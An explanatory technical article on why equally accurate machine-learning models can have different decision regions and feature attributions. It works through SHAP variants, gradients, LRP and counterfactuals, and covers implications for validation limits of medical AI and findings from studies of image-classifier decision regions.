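# Why explanations differ between AI systems built for the same task, and what this means for comparing explanation methods

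## Decision regions, explanation methods and validation boundaries

An explanation method is a procedure for describing what a trained AI system's outputs depend on. Engineers, auditors and regulators use these descriptions to look for faults, and sometimes to decide where a system is fit for use. Developers can build many different systems for the same task and apply many explanation methods to each, so the description they get depends on both the system and the method.

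Suppose a team builds a program that screens eye photographs for disease. The team uses one explanation method to identify which parts of a photograph the program relies on, concludes that the program will work whenever those parts are clearly visible, and records this as the limit of validated use. Another program with the same test accuracy might rely on different parts, and another explanation method might have picked out different parts for the original program. In either case the team would have set a different limit, and it could not tell from the accuracy figure which limit was right.

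In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 neural networks that differed only in random choices made during training. Networks with similar accuracy could put an input in the same class while explanation methods tied that class to different features in different networks. Researchers call the models that perform nearly as well as the best one a Rashomon set, and the differences among them multiplicity.

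### Scores, regions and boundaries

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers first compute a score, then assign a class by comparing the score with a threshold that someone has to choose. In *Decision region analysis for generalizability of artificial intelligence models* (2024), Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, trained networks to recognise patient attributes in chest X-rays. They set each threshold where the false positive and false negative rates were about equal, so that it would not favour either class.

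A simplified version of the eye-screening program reads only two numbers from a photograph, the amount of bleeding and the amount of fatty deposit, each on a scale from 0 to 1 with an average of 0.5. Program A computes 0.75 × bleeding + 0.25 × deposit and reports disease when this score is above 0.5. Every possible input is a point on a square, with bleeding increasing from left to right and deposit from bottom to top. The points that A labels "disease" fill the right-hand part of the square and form a decision region, the set of all inputs to which a system gives the same class. The decision boundary is the line between the two regions. For A, it is a steep line that runs from a bleeding value of 0.67 on the bottom edge to 0.33 on the top edge.

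Program B has the same weights reversed, 0.25 for bleeding and 0.75 for deposit. Its boundary is a shallow line, and its disease region fills the upper part of the sheet. Suppose the two amounts are equal in every photograph the team has collected. All the data then lie on the diagonal from bottom left to top right, where A and B compute the same score. Away from the diagonal, their scores differ. A photograph with bleeding of 0.9 and deposit of 0.1 scores 0.70 with A, which reports disease, and 0.30 with B, which does not. This photograph is an off-data input, meaning it is unlike those in the training and test data, so the team cannot find out which program handles it correctly by testing on its own collection.

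An input space with two features can be drawn on a sheet of paper. Burgon and colleagues used X-rays of 320 by 320 pixels, so their input space has more than a hundred thousand dimensions, but the definition of a decision region stays the same. The definition also works for inputs that aren't numerical. *Stemma* (2026), a paper on tracing the origin of language models, applies it to multiple-choice questions, where a decision region is the set of questions on which a model picks a given option.

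### What explanation methods read and return

Many explanation methods return an attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. A good attribution is faithful, meaning that it matches what the system computes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, argues that they all make assumptions, openly or not, about such things as what to compare the input with or what it means for a feature to be missing.

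**Gradients and Integrated Gradients.** A gradient measures how fast the score changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay put. The method needs the derivatives of the system and returns one slope per feature, which for program A is 0.75 for bleeding and 0.25 for deposit at every point. In a neural network the slopes vary from place to place, and they can be close to zero where the score has levelled off, even for a feature that did much to raise it. Integrated Gradients therefore averages the slopes along a straight line from a reference input, the baseline, to the actual input. Call the input *x* and the baseline *b*, and let *g*ᵢ(*t*) be the slope for feature *i* at the point a fraction *t* of the way from *b* to *x*. Feature *i* then gets its average slope times the distance it has moved:

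$$IG_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 g_i(t)\, dt$$

These attributions add up to the difference in score between the input and the baseline, and they depend on the baseline chosen. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a score that is the product of two features, evaluated at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature receives ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first feature receives 0 and the second receives 1, because only the second has changed. Both attributions are correct for their respective baselines.

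**Occlusion** needs no access to the inside of the system. It covers part of the input, or replaces it with a reference value, and measures how much the score drops. For an image, a patch slides across it and the drops form a map. Because occlusion removes only one part at a time, the results can be misleading when features act jointly. In the product example, setting either feature to zero takes the score from 1 to 0, so each gets full credit and the attributions add up to 2.

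**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)** uses a neural network's weights and activations to distribute the output score backwards, layer by layer, to the input features. The basic rule divides each unit's share among the units that feed it, in proportion to activation times connecting weight, and keeps the total the same from layer to layer. Other rules stabilise the division or amplify positive contributions, and users often mix rules across layers. Sarpong and Commey note that some rules assign relevance to a feature that has no effect on the output, and that custom rules can produce different explanations for two networks that compute the same function.

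LIME makes many altered copies of an input, records the system's score for each, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. The fit gives more weight to copies closer to the original. The simple model's coefficients are the explanation. The user chooses how to alter the copies and what counts as close, and different choices can yield different coefficients.

A counterfactual explanation is an input close to the original that the system puts in a different class. For a photograph with bleeding and deposit both at 0.9, the nearest point on A's boundary has bleeding of 0.42 and deposit of 0.74. Just beyond that point, A no longer reports disease. B scores the same point at 0.66 and still reports disease. The counterfactual is therefore correct for A but wrong for B, even though the two programs agree on every photograph in the collection.

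Some explanation methods return rules instead of numbers. Anchors, which Sarpong and Commey treat as a borderline case, searches for a rule under which the class the system assigns very probably stays the same. "Bleeding above 0.7" is a perfect rule for A, because no amount of deposit can then bring the score below 0.5. For B, the rule holds along the diagonal but fails away from it, so its apparent quality depends on which inputs the method samples. Related methods look for rules that define a model's domain of applicability, the region where its error is well below its average.

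Burgon and colleagues mapped a network's decision regions directly. They took three X-rays from patients in the same subgroup, laid a plane through them in the space of possible images, and sampled blends of the three evenly across that plane. The network's class for each blend shows where the regions lie on the plane, and the share of blends in each class estimates how much of the plane each region covers. The FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* offers the method as software called DRAGen. The map does not show which features determine where the regions lie.

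### Shapley values and the problem of the absent feature

SHAP is a family of attribution methods built on a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's joint payoff among its players. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) spells out the analogy: the features are the players, the model is the game and the prediction is the payout. Let *N* be the set of all *d* features, and let *v(S)* be the average score when only the features in the set *S* are known. Feature *i* then receives

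$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

The difference on the right is what feature *i* adds once the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the probability that exactly those features come before *i* in a random ordering of all features. A Shapley value is therefore the average amount a feature adds across all orderings. Shapley proved that only this formula meets four conditions together: the shares add up to the whole, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets zero, and the shares behave linearly when games are combined. The exact formula needs *v* for every subset of features, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so most SHAP software estimates the values or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model.

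The formula does not settle what *v* should be. Program A cannot run on bleeding alone, so something has to stand in for the missing deposit. The interventional version draws the absent feature from its overall distribution, independently of the known one. (Some authors, among them those behind *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), prefer the name "marginal".) The conditional version draws it only from cases that share the known value. For a photograph with both amounts at 0.9, program A has these average scores:

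| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bleeding only | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Deposit only | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The 0.80 is 0.75 × 0.9 plus 0.25 × 0.5, where 0.5 is the average deposit. In the conditional column, the deposit must equal the bleeding, as it does throughout the data, so the score is 0.90 once either amount is known.

Two features can arrive in two orders, each with weight ½. The interventional value of bleeding is ½(0.80 − 0.50) + ½(0.90 − 0.60) = 0.30, and deposit gets 0.10. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives a shortcut for linear models, the weight times the feature's distance from its average, which for bleeding also gives 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30. The conditional value of bleeding is ½(0.90 − 0.50) + ½(0.90 − 0.90) = 0.20, and deposit also gets 0.20. For program B, the interventional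 values swap to 0.10 and 0.30, while the conditional values stay at 0.20 each. The two versions therefore give different values for A, and only the interventional values differ between A and B.

Which version is better depends on what the user wants to know. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) favours the interventional version for explaining a model, because it credits only features that the model uses, whereas the conditional version spreads credit over correlated features. In an experiment on loan applications, changing applicants' features according to the interventional values lowered their predicted risk of default much more than changing them according to the conditional values. The experiment measured the model's own predictions, so it supports interventional values as an account of the model but is not evidence about what makes borrowers repay.

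*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both versions. The conditional version requires an additional model of how the features relate to each other. The interventional version queries the system on off-data inputs. For example, the 0.80 in the table averages over photographs with heavy bleeding and hardly any deposit, a combination the team has never seen. A lender's model may never read an applicant's race but still produce outputs that correlate with it through the neighbourhood, and conditional values can reveal this connection while interventional values cannot. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions are guaranteed to match only when the features are independent.

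### Validation boundaries

A validation boundary is the stated limit on the inputs and conditions for which someone claims that a system's tested performance holds. In July 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared iPredict-DR, a program that looks for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. The program is indicated for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only for photographs from one camera, the iCare DRSPlus. IDx-DR, an older program that does the same job on the same kind of photograph, is indicated for a different camera, the Topcon NW400. iPredict-DR is limited to the iCare camera because the manufacturer validated it with that camera, and the limit does not mean that the program failed on others.

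New tests can change such a limit. A third program, EyeArt, was initially cleared for use with two Canon cameras. The FDA (2023) added the Topcon NW400 after a clinical study in which EyeArt detected 70 of 73 diseased eyes with the Canon cameras and 68 of 72 with the Topcon.

In automated driving, the conditions within which a system is designed to function, which might include the type of road or the weather, are called its operational design domain. The international standard *Road Vehicles* sets out how to specify this domain. A system may still fail in the conditions it was designed for. According to UN News (2026), a new UN regulation requires manufacturers to supply evidence from simulation, track tests and real-world trials.

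A decision boundary follows from what the system computes, and it runs through the whole space of inputs, whether or not anyone has tested there. A validation boundary is a claim that people make and must support with evidence. A photograph from an unlisted camera can lie deep inside the disease region and still fall outside the validation boundary, while a borderline case from a listed camera falls inside it. The validation boundary may also depend on facts that are not in the system's input, such as the camera's model name.

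Explanations affect the validation boundary when a team uses them to decide which untested conditions to include. Suppose the team explains program A with interventional SHAP, sees that bleeding counts three times as much as deposit, and extends the validated use to photographs in which glare hides the deposit, so that the program reads it as zero. For a patient whose true amounts are both 0.9, A still scores 0.675 and reports disease. B, with an identical test record, scores 0.225 and misses the patient. Conditional SHAP would have given equal shares for A, and the team might then have required both features to be visible. That stricter limit would have been wiser even for A, which under glare scores only 0.45 for a milder case with bleeding of 0.6 and misses it. Neither set of SHAP values for the first patient reveals this failure, but a test on photographs with glare would have.

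## What equal performance on the same task leaves undetermined

Two systems can be "the same" in several senses, and the stronger the sense, the more their explanations must agree. A test report usually establishes only that the systems are about equally accurate, which doesn't mean their explanations will agree.

### Five senses of sameness

| What the two systems share | Explanations that must agree |
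|---|---|
| Accuracy | None |
| Labels on the test set | Summaries computed from those labels alone |
| Labels on every input | Correct descriptions of the decision regions |
| Scores on every input | Anything computed only from inputs and scores, with the same settings |
| Internals | Everything, with the same settings |

Equally accurate systems can make mistakes on different inputs. If two yes-or-no classifiers are each wrong on 5% of cases, they can disagree on up to 10%, because one of them must be wrong wherever they disagree.

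Two systems that give the same label to every case in a test set also have the same error rate for every group of patients in it. Most explanation methods depend on how a system behaves outside the test set. LIME, occlusion and counterfactual searches run the system on altered inputs, and two systems that agree on the test set can respond to those differently.

If two systems give the same label for every possible input, their decision regions are identical. A map of the regions or a rule that guarantees a class is then correct for both systems or for neither, and an exact search for the nearest counterfactual gives the same result for both. The scores behind the labels can still differ, so attributions can differ too, because they usually explain scores.

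Systems with equal scores on every input are functionally equivalent. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP give such systems identical explanations when they use only inputs and scores, and the user keeps the same baseline, background data and random draws. Gradients and Integrated Gradients also agree, because a function's slopes depend only on the function. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) called this property implementation invariance, required it of attribution methods, and pointed out that LRP and a related method, DeepLift, lack it. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) had already listed DeepLift, deconvolution networks and guided backpropagation as methods that depend on how a network is built.

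Some layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) rules can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function. Suppose one network passes *x*₁ straight to the output and ignores *x*₂. Another computes *x*₁ + *x*₂ in one hidden unit and *x*₂ in a second, then subtracts the second from the first. Both networks output *x*₁ for every input. At the input (1, 1), an LRP rule that sends relevance back only along positive contributions gives (1, 0) for the first network. For the other network, it sends all the relevance to the unit that computes *x*₁ + *x*₂, then divides it equally between the two inputs, giving (½, ½). The basic LRP rule gives (1, 0) for both.

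*Explaining Explanations* (2020) defends the requirement by arguing that, without it, attributions might reflect unimportant details of a network's structure instead of its decision surface. That is a good reason when the user wants to know how outputs depend on inputs, but an engineer debugging the network may want to know that it reads *x*₂ and then cancels it out.

Two systems have equal internals when they have the same architecture and parameters. This is stricter than functional equivalence. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves every score unchanged, but an explanation that refers to either unit by its position now identifies the wrong one. When the internals are equal, any difference between explanations must come from the explanation methods or their settings.

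### Identical regions with different attributions

Take two models that answer "yes" when their score is above 0:

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 \qquad\qquad g(x) = (x_1 + x_2)^3$$

Cubing a number does not change its sign, so *f* and *g* give the same label on every input. To explain the input (2, 1), set absent features to a baseline of zero. With neither feature, only the first, only the second, and both, *f* scores 0, 2, 1 and 3, while *g* scores 0, 8, 1 and 27. The Shapley values for *f* are simply (2, 1). For *g* they are

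$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(8-0) + \tfrac12(27-1) = 17, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(27-8) = 10$$

The first feature's share of the total falls from 67% to 63%. Here *x*₁ still ranks first, but the order can also change. The score (*x*₁ + *x*₂)(1 + 2*x*₂²) has the same sign as *x*₁ + *x*₂ everywhere, because the second factor is always positive. At (2, 1) its Shapley values are (4, 5), so *x*₂ ranks first.

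Each of these attributions is faithful to the score it explains. Applying the Shapley formula to the labels instead, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", gives (½, ½) for all three models. The same issue arises with a single classifier, where teams must choose whether to explain its probability or the log-odds from which it computes that probability. Both scales have the same decision regions but can lead to different attributions.

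### Identical attributions with different regions

Suppose two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are equal in all the data a team has, and each averages zero. Model A's score is *x*₁, model B's is *x*₂, and model C's is the average of the two. Each model outputs "yes" when its score is above 0. A and B are extreme versions of the two eye-screening programs, since each uses only one feature.

| | A | B | C |
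|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley values at (2, 2) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Conditional Shapley values at (2, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Nearest boundary point to (2, 2) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Answer at (2, −1) | yes | no | yes |
| Answer at (1, −2) | yes | no | no |

The three models have equal scores on every case in the data, so no test on such data can tell them apart. Their boundaries are a vertical line, a horizontal line and a diagonal line. A and B give opposite answers throughout the upper-left and lower-right quarters of the plane.

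The conditional values must agree because they use only cases on the line *x*₁ = *x*₂, where the three scores are equal. For the same reason, if any two models' scores match throughout the data, their exact conditional values also match for every input in the data, even if the models differ elsewhere. A team that compared A and B by their conditional values would find perfect agreement and could wrongly conclude that the two models are interchangeable at (2, −1).

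Conditional Shapley values can credit a feature that the model ignores even if its correlation with a feature the model uses is imperfect. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) considers a model whose output is *x*₁, where *x*₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and *x*₂ matches it with probability *p*. With *p* = 0.9 and both features at 1, the conditional values are 0.30 for *x*₁ and 0.20 for *x*₂, while the interventional values are 0.50 and 0. The paper calls the conditional result misleading.

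Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommended the interventional version for nearly all uses, arguing that the conditional version confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred the conditional version for risk management because the interventional one relies on off-data inputs. However, A, B and C differ only on off-data inputs, and the interventional version distinguishes them by querying those inputs. Whether this is an advantage depends on whether inputs like (2, −1) can occur in use.

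The values (1, 1) can come from the choice of method, as when the conditional version explains A, or from the choice of model, as when the interventional version explains C. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* found a similar pattern in an experiment on gene activity. Lasso regression tends to keep only a few features, as A does, and conditional values recovered more of the relevant genes from the Lasso model than interventional values did. Elastic Net regression shares weight among correlated features, as C does, and interventional values recovered more of the relevant genes from it than from the Lasso model.

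The interventional version can also miss differences. Consider two variants of model C. One replaces the average with the smaller of the two features, so it outputs "yes" only if both are positive. The other uses the larger, so one positive feature is enough. Both variants give the same scores as C throughout the data and treat the two features symmetrically, so the Shapley formula must split the score evenly in every case in the data, giving (1, 1) at (2, 2), for example. But at (2, −1), the variant that uses the smaller feature outputs "no" and the other outputs "yes". To find out whether two models have the same regions, a team has to compare their outputs away from the data, because matching attributions on the data cannot establish it.

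### From the Rashomon effect to formal definitions

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) observed that many different models often predict about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same crime. One of his examples is a regression that uses five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest. He wrote out three such equations, and only one variable appeared in more than one of them, so each gave a different picture of which variables matter. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. With decision trees, removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different tree that was almost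 as accurate.

Breiman criticised statisticians who fit a model and then read it as a description of how nature produced the data. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) presents his argument that they cannot determine which of many equally good models generated the data. Explaining a system is a different task, because the explanation only has to be true of that system. "Only *x*₁ matters" is a correct explanation of model A even if *x*₂ is what matters in the world, but A's accuracy does not justify applying that explanation to model B or to the world.

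Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned the idea into a definition. Let *F* be a model class, *L*(*f*) the expected loss of model *f*, and *f*₀ a reference model, which is often the best one available. The Rashomon set for a tolerance ε is

$$R(\epsilon) = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L(f_0) + \epsilon \,\}$$

Since nobody knows the expected loss exactly, researchers estimate it from a sample. They generally cannot find the whole set for neural networks either, so Apicella and colleagues instead use the near-best members of a pool of trained networks. Fisher and colleagues also defined model class reliance, the range from the least to the most that any model in the set relies on a given variable. When this range is wide, researchers can infer little about a variable's importance in one good model from its importance in another.

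The tolerance is a judgement. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, recommend setting it above zero, because a model that is slightly worse on the training data may turn out to be the best one in use. They say that a problem has predictive multiplicity if some model in the set gives at least one training case a different class from the reference model. They measure its extent over *n* cases in two ways:

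$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{f \in R(\epsilon)} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \ne f_0(x_i)]$$

$$\text{discrepancy} = \max_{f \in R(\epsilon)} \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \ne f_0(x_i)]$$

Here *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the class that model *f* assigns, and the bold 1 equals one when the classes differ and zero otherwise. Ambiguity is the share of cases whose class would change under at least one rival model. Discrepancy is the largest share whose class would change if the team switched to a single rival model.

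Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 cases, 25 at each corner of a square. Two opposite corners are positive and the other two are negative. A straight boundary can get at most three corners right, and four classifiers do so, each getting a different corner wrong. Any two of them disagree on 50 cases, so the discrepancy is 50%. Whichever classifier is chosen, at least one of the others classifies each case differently, so the ambiguity is 100%. Marx and colleagues also examined the news organisation ProPublica's records of criminal defendants, where the task was to predict who would reoffend. One model was only 1% less accurate than the best model but disagreed with it on over 17% of people. The choice of model affected the predictions for 44%.

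These measures count only changes of class. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) counts a conflict when the predicted risk shifts by at least a chosen amount. A patient whose risk moves from 10% to 40% can then count, even if the class stays the same.

For explanations, a general definition by Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, is useful. Two models exhibit multiplicity if they are similar on every chosen performance measure but differ by more than a threshold on some other quantity. To apply this to explanations, let *E*(*f*, *x*) be the explanation that a method *E* with fixed settings returns for model *f* at input *x*, and let *d* be a distance between explanations. There is explanation multiplicity at *x* if two models *f* and *g* in the Rashomon set satisfy

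$$f(x) = g(x) \quad\text{and}\quad d\big(E(f,x),\,E(g,x)\big) > \tau$$

where τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. If *d* adds up the absolute differences, A and B are 4 apart at (2, 2) under interventional SHAP and 0 apart under conditional SHAP. The amount of explanation multiplicity therefore depends on the method as well as on the models. Some authors use the term more loosely. Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026), in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, apply it whenever several explanations of the same case seem equally plausible, which would also cover two methods disagreeing about a single model.

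### Underspecification and procedural multiplicity

A Rashomon set contains every good model of a given kind, including models that a particular team would never produce. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) instead examines the pipeline, the procedure that turns data into a trained model. A pipeline is underspecified, in the paper's terms, if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Developers often treat these models as equivalent, but they can behave very differently in use.

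One of their examples is an epidemic forecast. In the standard model, each infected person initially infects β others a day and recovers after *D* days on average, so early case numbers grow at a daily rate of β − 1/*D*. This rate is 0.3 if β is 0.5 and *D* is 5 days, and also if β is 0.4 and *D* is 10 days. Both versions fit early case counts equally well, but the five-day version predicts that 23% of the population will be infected at once at the peak, and the ten-day version predicts 40%.

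Genetics has a close counterpart to *x*₁ = *x*₂. People often inherit neighbouring genetic variants together, so a model can rely on any of several variants and predict a disease about equally well. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check a model against specific requirements that ordinary held-out data do not cover. For example, a stress test could run an eye-screening program on photographs with glare.

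*Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) distinguishes predictive multiplicity from procedural multiplicity, in which equally accurate models have different decision surfaces. Such models must disagree on some possible input, but the data will not reveal the disagreement unless they contain such an input. Procedural multiplicity describes A, B and C well, but it leaves out models like *x*₁ + *x*₂ and its cube, which have the same decision surface and still receive different attributions.

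Black and colleagues describe a consequence for lending. US law requires lenders to give unsuccessful applicants the principal reasons for a refusal. Two equally accurate models may refuse the same person for different reasons, one of which may be much easier to act on. Each explanation could be correct for its own model. If the lender chose the model whose reason is harder to act on, the applicant can still ask why, and the lender cannot justify the choice by accuracy alone.

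### Whether more data or a better metric would leave one model

One objection is that different models perform equally well because data is scarce. If so, models and their explanations would converge on those of the single best model as they improve.

Black and colleagues prove a limit on how often equally accurate models disagree on average. The best possible classifier picks the more probable class for each input. Let *r* be its error rate, and suppose that the probability of "yes" is always more than *c* away from ½. If all models in a set have error rate *e*, two models drawn at random from it disagree on average on at most a fraction (*e* − *r*)/*c* of cases. With *e* at 12%, *r* at 10% and *c* at 0.25, the limit is 8%, and it shrinks to zero as *e* approaches *r*.

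In practice models are often far from that point, and progress towards it can be uneven. Black and colleagues also show that average disagreement is between half and twice the variance, which here means how often a model departs from the majority vote of its set. More data should reduce the variance. A more flexible model class can lower the error rate but raise the variance, so better accuracy sometimes comes with more disagreement.

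Noise in the outcomes can also enlarge the share of good models, according to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Noise makes overfitting easier, so developers move to simpler model classes, where a larger fraction of the models is close to the best. Ganesh and colleagues note that better data can make up for a limited sample but cannot remove randomness in the process itself.

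The theorem also covers only inputs drawn from the same source as the data. A, B and C already agree on such inputs, and a million more cases with *x*₁ = *x*₂ would not reduce their disagreement at (2, −1). The objection is therefore right about predictions on inputs from that source, but it does not extend to decision regions elsewhere or to explanations that depend on them.

Measuring the error of the scores instead of the labels can separate *x*₁ + *x*₂ from its cube, but not A, B and C, whose scores are equal throughout the data. The team could add a preference for small weights. Minimising the sum of squared weights would select C from all weighted averages of the two features. This would leave one model and one explanation, but the preference is a convention and provides no evidence that C is right at (2, −1). Marx and colleagues similarly note that choosing among their four classifiers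 cannot improve performance on new cases, because all four do equally well.

Data of a different kind can rule out more of these models. If the team finds a case at (2, −1) and the correct answer is "yes", it can rule out B. If the correct answer at (1, −2) is also "yes", it can rule out C. The model that uses the larger feature gives the same answers as A on both cases, so the team needs a third case, such as (−1, 2), to tell those two apart.

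## How much decision regions differ between trained networks

Models A, B and C are toy models built to give the same answers on the data and different answers elsewhere. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, looked for such differences in real image classifiers by mapping their decision regions. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplane, bird and frog. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so an input is a list of 3,072 numbers, and any map can show only a tiny part of the input space.

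### A map through three images

The method starts with three photographs picked at random from the training data. Call them *p*, *q* and *r*. They define a plane in the input space, and every point on it has the form

$$p + a\,(q - p) + b\,(r - p)$$

Setting *a* and *b* to 0 gives the photograph *p*, and setting both to ⅓ gives an equal blend of all three. The researchers lay a grid of 2,500 points over the part of the plane that contains the photographs and extends slightly beyond them. A network classifies the image at each point, and the researchers colour the points by class to make a map. Burgon and colleagues used the same kind of plane for their chest X-rays.

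To compare two networks *f* and *g*, the researchers run both on the same points and count the matches. They repeat this for 500 sets of three photographs, or 1.25 million points in all. If *S*ᵢ is the grid for set *i*, the score is

$$R(f,g) = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{i=1}^{500} \frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{x \in S_i} \mathbf{1}[f(x) = g(x)]$$

Their reproducibility score is the average share of points that the two networks put in the same class. Networks with identical regions on these planes score 100%, but networks with unrelated regions can still score about 33%. This happens if each network splits every plane evenly between the same three classes and places its regions independently of the other.

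### Why the plane has to pass near real images

A map of a random part of the input space would show very little, as Somepalli and colleagues prove for networks that vary smoothly. Take a network whose score lies between 0 and 1, and suppose that the scores of two images never differ by more than *L*/√*n* times the distance between them, where *n* is the number of values in an image. The distance from an all-black image to an all-white one is √*n*, so *L* limits how much the score can change across the whole space. For an image made of random pixels, the score is then within *t* of its median with probability at least

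$$1 - \frac{L\, e^{-2\pi n t^2 / L^2}}{\pi t \sqrt{n}}$$

With *n* = 3,072 and *L* = 5, more than 99.9% of random-pixel images score within 0.1 of the median. Each pixel has only a small influence, and thousands of random influences mostly cancel out. The guaranteed share drops quickly for steeper networks, to 29% when *L* is 20. Real classifiers can be much steeper still near photographs, where a barely visible change may alter the predicted class.

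A supplement to *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* maps decision regions on planes through random-pixel images. A DenseNet put all of them in the class "bird", while a vision transformer put them in "frog" or "automobile". Comparing two networks on such planes would mostly show whether they share a default class.

Planes through photographs have much more structure, but most points on them are still off-data inputs, such as an image that is half frog and half aeroplane. The reproducibility score measures agreement near the data, where LIME, occlusion and similar methods also query a system.

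### What the maps showed

The study covered four kinds of network. Convolutional networks, such as ResNet, DenseNet and VGG, slide small filters across an image. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and compute how much each patch should draw on the others. MLP-Mixers also use patches but combine them with simpler layers. Fully connected networks feed every value from one layer into every unit of the next.

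The convolutional networks had very similar decision regions, while the transformer, the Mixer and the fully connected network differed from them and from one another. On one plane through images of an aeroplane, a frog and a bird, the transformer and the Mixer had an "automobile" region in every run, and none of the convolutional networks did. The fully connected network's regions were the most broken up. ResNet has skip connections, which let a signal bypass some layers, and VGG doesn't, but this made little difference to their regions.

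Somepalli and colleagues also trained each network several times from different random starting weights. The table shows the agreement between repeat runs for three training algorithms: stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Adam, and SGD combined with SAM, which favours solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the error.

| Network | Test accuracy (SGD) | Agreement, SGD | Agreement, Adam | Agreement, SGD + SAM |
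|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.3% | 83.7% | 79.8% | 87.2% |
| VGG-19 | 93.1% | 80.9% | 81.2% | 84.2% |
| MLP-Mixer | 82.0% | 66.5% | 67.8% | 68.1% |
| Vision transformer | 75.5% | 75.1% | 69.6% | 75.2% |

Wider convolutional networks had more similar decision regions, and the widest reached 86.6% agreement when trained with SGD. Distillation, in which a new network learns from the outputs of a trained one, also made the regions more similar in almost every pairing.

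Differences of a few percentage points in agreement deserve little weight. In a side experiment, the researchers compared networks trained with and without mixup, a technique that adds blended images to the training data. The two versions of the transformer agreed on 80.8% of points, more than two transformers trained the same way did.

### Fragments near the interpolation threshold

The size of a network can matter as much as its type. Somepalli and colleagues varied the width of ResNet-18 from 1 to 64, its standard value, and mislabeled 20% of the training images. At a width of about 10, the network is just large enough to fit nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones. Test error peaks at this point, called the interpolation threshold, and falls again in wider networks.

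The researchers averaged the number of separate regions per plane over 1,000 planes. This average rose sharply at the threshold, and agreement between repeat runs dropped. The drop also appeared when they kept the starting weights fixed and varied the sampling of the training data. With correct labels, the average had only a small peak, at a width of about 7, and agreement dipped slightly.

Wider networks also fit the mislabelled images, but with fewer regions, so the need to fit those images does not fully explain the extra regions. A mislabelled image sat in the middle of its region in the wide networks, but just inside the edge in networks at the threshold. The regions around these images grew with width while test error fell, so Somepalli and colleagues attribute the error peak to unstable fragments that the data did not require. A counterfactual explanation for a network at the threshold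 could easily end in a fragment that the next training run would not produce.

### Separating architecture from accuracy

The networks in the table did not perform the task equally well, which weakens the evidence that networks can perform the same task with different regions. Somepalli and colleagues write that ResNet-18 and the transformer make similar predictions on test data, but their accuracies of 95.3% and 75.5% mean that the two networks must disagree on at least 19.8% of test images. Some of the difference in their regions may exist only because the transformer, a small version chosen for fast training, learned the task less well.

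Accuracy and agreement are closely linked. Lei, He and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, define decision boundary variability as the probability that two training runs of the same network put an input in different classes. They estimated it from ten runs per setting on 100,000 synthetic images that resembled the training data. Variability fell with longer training and more data, rose with wrong labels, and closely followed test error throughout. They also prove that if *V* is the variability and *E* the average error on inputs from the data source, then

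$$E \ge 1 - \sqrt{1 - V}, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad V \le 1 - (1 - E)^2$$

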